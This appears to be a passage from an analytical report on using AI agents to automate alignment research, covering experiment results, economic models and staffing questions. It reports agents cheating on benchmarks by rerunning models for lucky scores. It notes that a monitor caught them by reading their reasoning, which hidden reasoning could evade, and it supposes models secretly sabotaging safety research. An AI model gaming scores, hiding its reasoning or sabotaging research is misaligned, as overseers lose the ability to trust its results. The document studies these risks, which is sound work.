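An earlier Anthropic study, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, supports the same conclusion. Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked nine agents to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements, a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. On a scale where 0 is the weak model's performance and 1 is the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers, two of the researchers reached 0.23 after seven days of tuning existing methods. The agents reached 0.97 in five days. They worked a total of 800 hours and cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour, including the chips for experiments.

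One of the agents' best ideas did much worse outside the test, gaining half a point on Anthropic's production systems, which was within the noise. Wen and colleagues suspect that they did not extract enough information from the production model, and that such ideas exploit features of the data on which agents found them. They conclude that the main bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and running experiments to designing evaluations. If so, agents make evaluation infrastructure scarcer, because their hundreds of attempts can exploit any flaw in a benchmark.

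Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the agents' 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In two-thirds of these cases, the agent reran the same model in the hope of a lucky score. None of the 39 became a reported result. Another copy of Claude Opus 4.8 monitored the agents and caught cheating partly by reading their written reasoning, so a future model that hid its reasoning would be harder to catch. A person reviewing all 1,601 methods for 15 minutes each would need about 400 hours, or ten working weeks.

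The most relevant test for a crunch period used a weaker model to align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 had 60 hours to design training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. It closed 65% of the gap on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. The 65% may be inflated because the agents had optimised against the same kind of audit. Nobody has tested whether the gains survive further reinforcement learning. All these results come from Anthropic, but it has published the software so that others can repeat the work on open models.

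### Questions without a score

In July 2026 the same Claude model did much worse on a different kind of task. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents running on Opus 4.8 on the central questions of two unpublished papers. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model's data no longer resemble its training data. The agents had six days, $3,000 of model use per paper, chips for experiments and web access. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the results as conference reviewers would.

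The agents did all the engineering. They debugged rented chips, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete manuscripts, although nine of eleven colleagues the researchers surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors they could not fix. Both papers still failed, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6. One reviewer called the experimental choices "bizarre", and the other objected that the agent had concluded that no signal could work after a few failed.

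Compute was not the limiting input. One run used just over a third of its model budget and the other about 40%. The agent working on the personas paper had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When experiments failed, the agents narrowed their claims and never started over with a different idea.

The agents also had plenty of criticism. Automated reviewers rejected draft after draft and raised many of the faults that human experts later raised. But they listed fatal faults among trivial ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats. An experienced researcher could have told the agents which objection mattered after spending an hour on a draft. The automated reviewers might also have rejected good papers, so their accuracy is uncertain.

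A repeat of one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in a similar way, but the agent spent its whole $3,000 budget in just over two days, and only the last few hundred dollars went to writing the paper. A larger budget might have helped that run, but the agent had spent most of its money on small tests before scaling up any one method.

The study warrants caution. It covered only two papers, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them and had their own answers to the questions. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the lead researchers are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. The researchers could not test Anthropic's strongest model, and developers have released better models since.

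Even so, both this study and the August one used Opus 4.8, so the model's ability cannot explain the difference in results. The August agents could see from a score within the hour whether an idea worked, while the July agents had to judge for themselves what would count as an answer.

### What developers report about their own research

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published figures on how much of their research is now done by AI agents. On 6 September OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

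The agents in the same announcement still needed human help. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours required at least one human intervention, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. If a team completed 100 such tasks a day, at least 50 would need someone to step in. At ten minutes each, that would take more than eight hours, or one person's whole day. The reported share excludes failed tasks, which may have used more time.

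eWeek adds that planning was a small part of what the agents did, and that most of it was coding, running evaluations and fixing infrastructure. OpenAI's researchers also ran more experiments per person than ever in August. Their supply of compute had grown substantially as well, so the agents' contribution is hard to separate from that of the extra chips.

Anthropic uses a different measure. In a September post on the pace of AI development, it estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise this work. Anthropic's own models made the ratings behind the estimate. The figure covers research of every kind, so it does not measure how much safety work Claude leads.

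### Which input holds agents back

Two economic models describe when agents speed up research and what stops them. Cunningham and colleagues start from a loop. Better algorithms produce more capable models from the same training compute, and more capable models help find the next improvement. Each link has an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. Progress accelerates without extra people or chips if

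e₁ + e₂ × e₃ > 1

Here e₁ is the effect of existing algorithms on the rate of further improvement, which is usually below 1 because the easy ideas are found first. The effect of better algorithms on model capability is e₂, and the effect of model capability on the rate of improvement is e₃. With e₁ = 0.5, e₂ = 0.5 and e₃ = 0.6, the total, e₁ + e₂e₃, is 0.8 and the acceleration fades. If e₃ rises to 1.2, the total is 1.1 and progress speeds up by itself.

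A shortage of any of several inputs can weaken the loop. The last column of this table applies their list to a safety team.

| Input | When it holds research back | What it would mean for a safety team |
|---|---|---|
| Human labour | Agents can do some parts of research but not others, for example because they lack taste | Experiments pile up that nobody has judged |
| Experiment compute | Better models are of little use without more experiments | Agents propose work that waits for chips |
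| Inference compute | Good models exist, but there are too few chips to run many copies | The team has to ration its agents |
| Data | High-quality data run short, though some researchers think better algorithms mostly make data go further | Too few realistic examples of the failure it is trying to fix |
| Training compute | Progress depends on larger training runs | Its agents stop getting better |

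Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the loop is currently too weak to sustain itself. Each one-point gain on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities would have to raise research productivity by 15%, but a rough calculation from reported gains among engineers gives about 9%. They think that figure has been rising.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models research in which a fixed stock of chips supplies agent labour. Capability is the share of research tasks that agents can do, and efficiency is how much research a chip produces on those tasks. In the model, efficiency gains act like growth in the number of agents, but the tasks that only people can do eventually limit progress. Capability gains alone are also not enough, because the same chips have to cover more tasks.

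In Tadepalli's model, self-sustaining acceleration therefore requires both capability and efficiency to more than double each time cumulative research doubles. Tadepalli estimates that capability doubles 3.45 times and efficiency 1.07 times per doubling of research, but the margins of error are wide and include values below 1 for both. In simulations that allow for this uncertainty, self-sustaining acceleration occurs 49% of the time. The model leaves out experiment compute, which Whitfill and Wu's frontier-scale estimate suggests could be decisive, so the true chance may be lower.

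The same model can show what a human surge would add to a team that already has many agents. Let L be the number of people and X the research labour that the agents supply, counted in researchers. If agents can do a share q of the tasks, and q is no more than X/(L + X), output is

(q^(1/s) × X^((s − 1)/s) + (1 − q)^(1/s) × L^((s − 1)/s))^(s/(s − 1))

Here s is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Above that share, people and agents are interchangeable and output is L + X. The table uses Tadepalli's value of s = 0.61 and assumes the team has ten researchers' worth of agents for each person.

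| Share of tasks agents can do | Output compared with people alone | Gain from doubling the agents | Gain from doubling the people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.7 times | 1% | 96% |
| 50% | 4.3 times | 11% | 71% |
| 80% | 9.9 times | 56% | 20% |
| 95% | 11 times | 91% | 9% |

Having many agents does not by itself make people less useful. When agents can do only half the tasks, doubling the people raises output six times as much as doubling the agents. A human surge adds little only when agents can do nearly everything. These results assume unlimited experiment compute, no duplicated work, and recruits as good as existing staff at the tasks agents cannot do. The last assumption is the weakest, because the tasks left to people seem to need the most experience.

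### Whether newcomers would still matter

Some evidence suggests that people to judge and check what agents produce will remain scarce in a crunch period. The two rejected papers failed for lack of judgement, and most of the analysis in the Hugging Face investigation went unchecked. Human checking may also grow harder as agents improve. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that training pressure tends to leave the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to catch. Agents' errors may not look like human errors, and some of their solutions may rest on arguments that people cannot evaluate. Agents that share weights and training data may make the same mistakes, so a second agent's approval is worth less than a second person's.

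On this view, a staff surge is more useful with agents than without them, because each newcomer who can tell a sound result from a merely plausible one lets the team use more of what its agents produce. Checking results might suit university researchers with years of experience in experimental design, even if they have never worked at an AI company.

The opposing view is that only people already in place will matter by then. New recruits typically start by writing code, running experiments and fixing what breaks, which agents already do well. Someone senior has to explain the problem whether they are working with a recruit or an agent, and the agent then costs far less per hour. The tasks that only humans can do require knowing a particular company's models, tools and people, and having its trust. If agents also speed up AI development, the crunch period may end before a newcomer has gained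 any of this knowledge or trust.

Both views could be right about different newcomers. A recent graduate hired to run experiments would compete with agents that cost $4 an hour. A specialist who can recognize a dangerous biology answer, or who has spent years finding flaws in benchmarks, would add something that agents lack. The case for existing staff is strongest inside AI developers, where context and permission matter most, and weaker for work on open-weight models or public records, which a newcomer can start without either.

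The second view also implies that the timing of a surge matters more than its size. People who join a year before a crunch period could already be in place when it begins. An extra person can still do harm if she starts a hundred agents that all send approval requests to the same few people. The delays described earlier would then occur with far fewer recruits.

### Safety and capabilities research at different speeds

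Agents could speed up capabilities research more than safety research. Developers can measure whether a model has become faster, cheaper or better at coding, and agents do best when they have a score. Companies also have a stronger commercial reason to build tools for capabilities work. Many safety questions have no agreed measure of success, such as whether a model that behaves well in tests would do so when it isn't being monitored. A model with hidden aims might also do honest work on coding tools but sabotage research meant to expose it.

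Even the measurable part of safety may fall behind capability. Chen and colleagues trained small models for half an hour and tested them on fixed questions, which let them try hundreds of ideas. But the most important failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, and seeing them reliably could take many long runs. Chen and colleagues expect alignment to keep improving, but possibly more slowly than capability.

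Two arguments point the other way. First, some capabilities research, especially on pretraining, depends so heavily on compute that extra labour would add little, while theory and much threat modelling need hardly any chips, so agents could multiply that work if they became good at it. Second, capabilities researchers may lose their fast feedback as models take on longer tasks, because testing a model on a week-long task takes a week.

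Suppose, hypothetically, that agents can do 90% of capabilities research but only 60% of safety research, and do that work ten times as fast as people. By Amdahl's law, capabilities research would go 5.3 times as fast as without agents (1/(0.1 + 0.09)), and safety research 2.2 times as fast (1/(0.4 + 0.06)). If a surge then doubled the number of people who can do the remaining 40% of safety work, and they could share it evenly, safety research would go 3.8 times as fast as without agents or the surge. That is a large gain, but safety research would still fall further behind capabilities research.

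In the same example, raising the share of safety work that agents can do from 60% to 80% would make the work 3.6 times as fast, nearly as much as doubling the people. One way to raise that share is to turn vague safety questions into ones with a score, which people can do before a crunch period with public models. But a team may come to treat the scored questions as the whole problem. Agents cannot improve a model's score on a failure that is too new or too rare to have a benchmark, and such a failure may be the reason for the surge.
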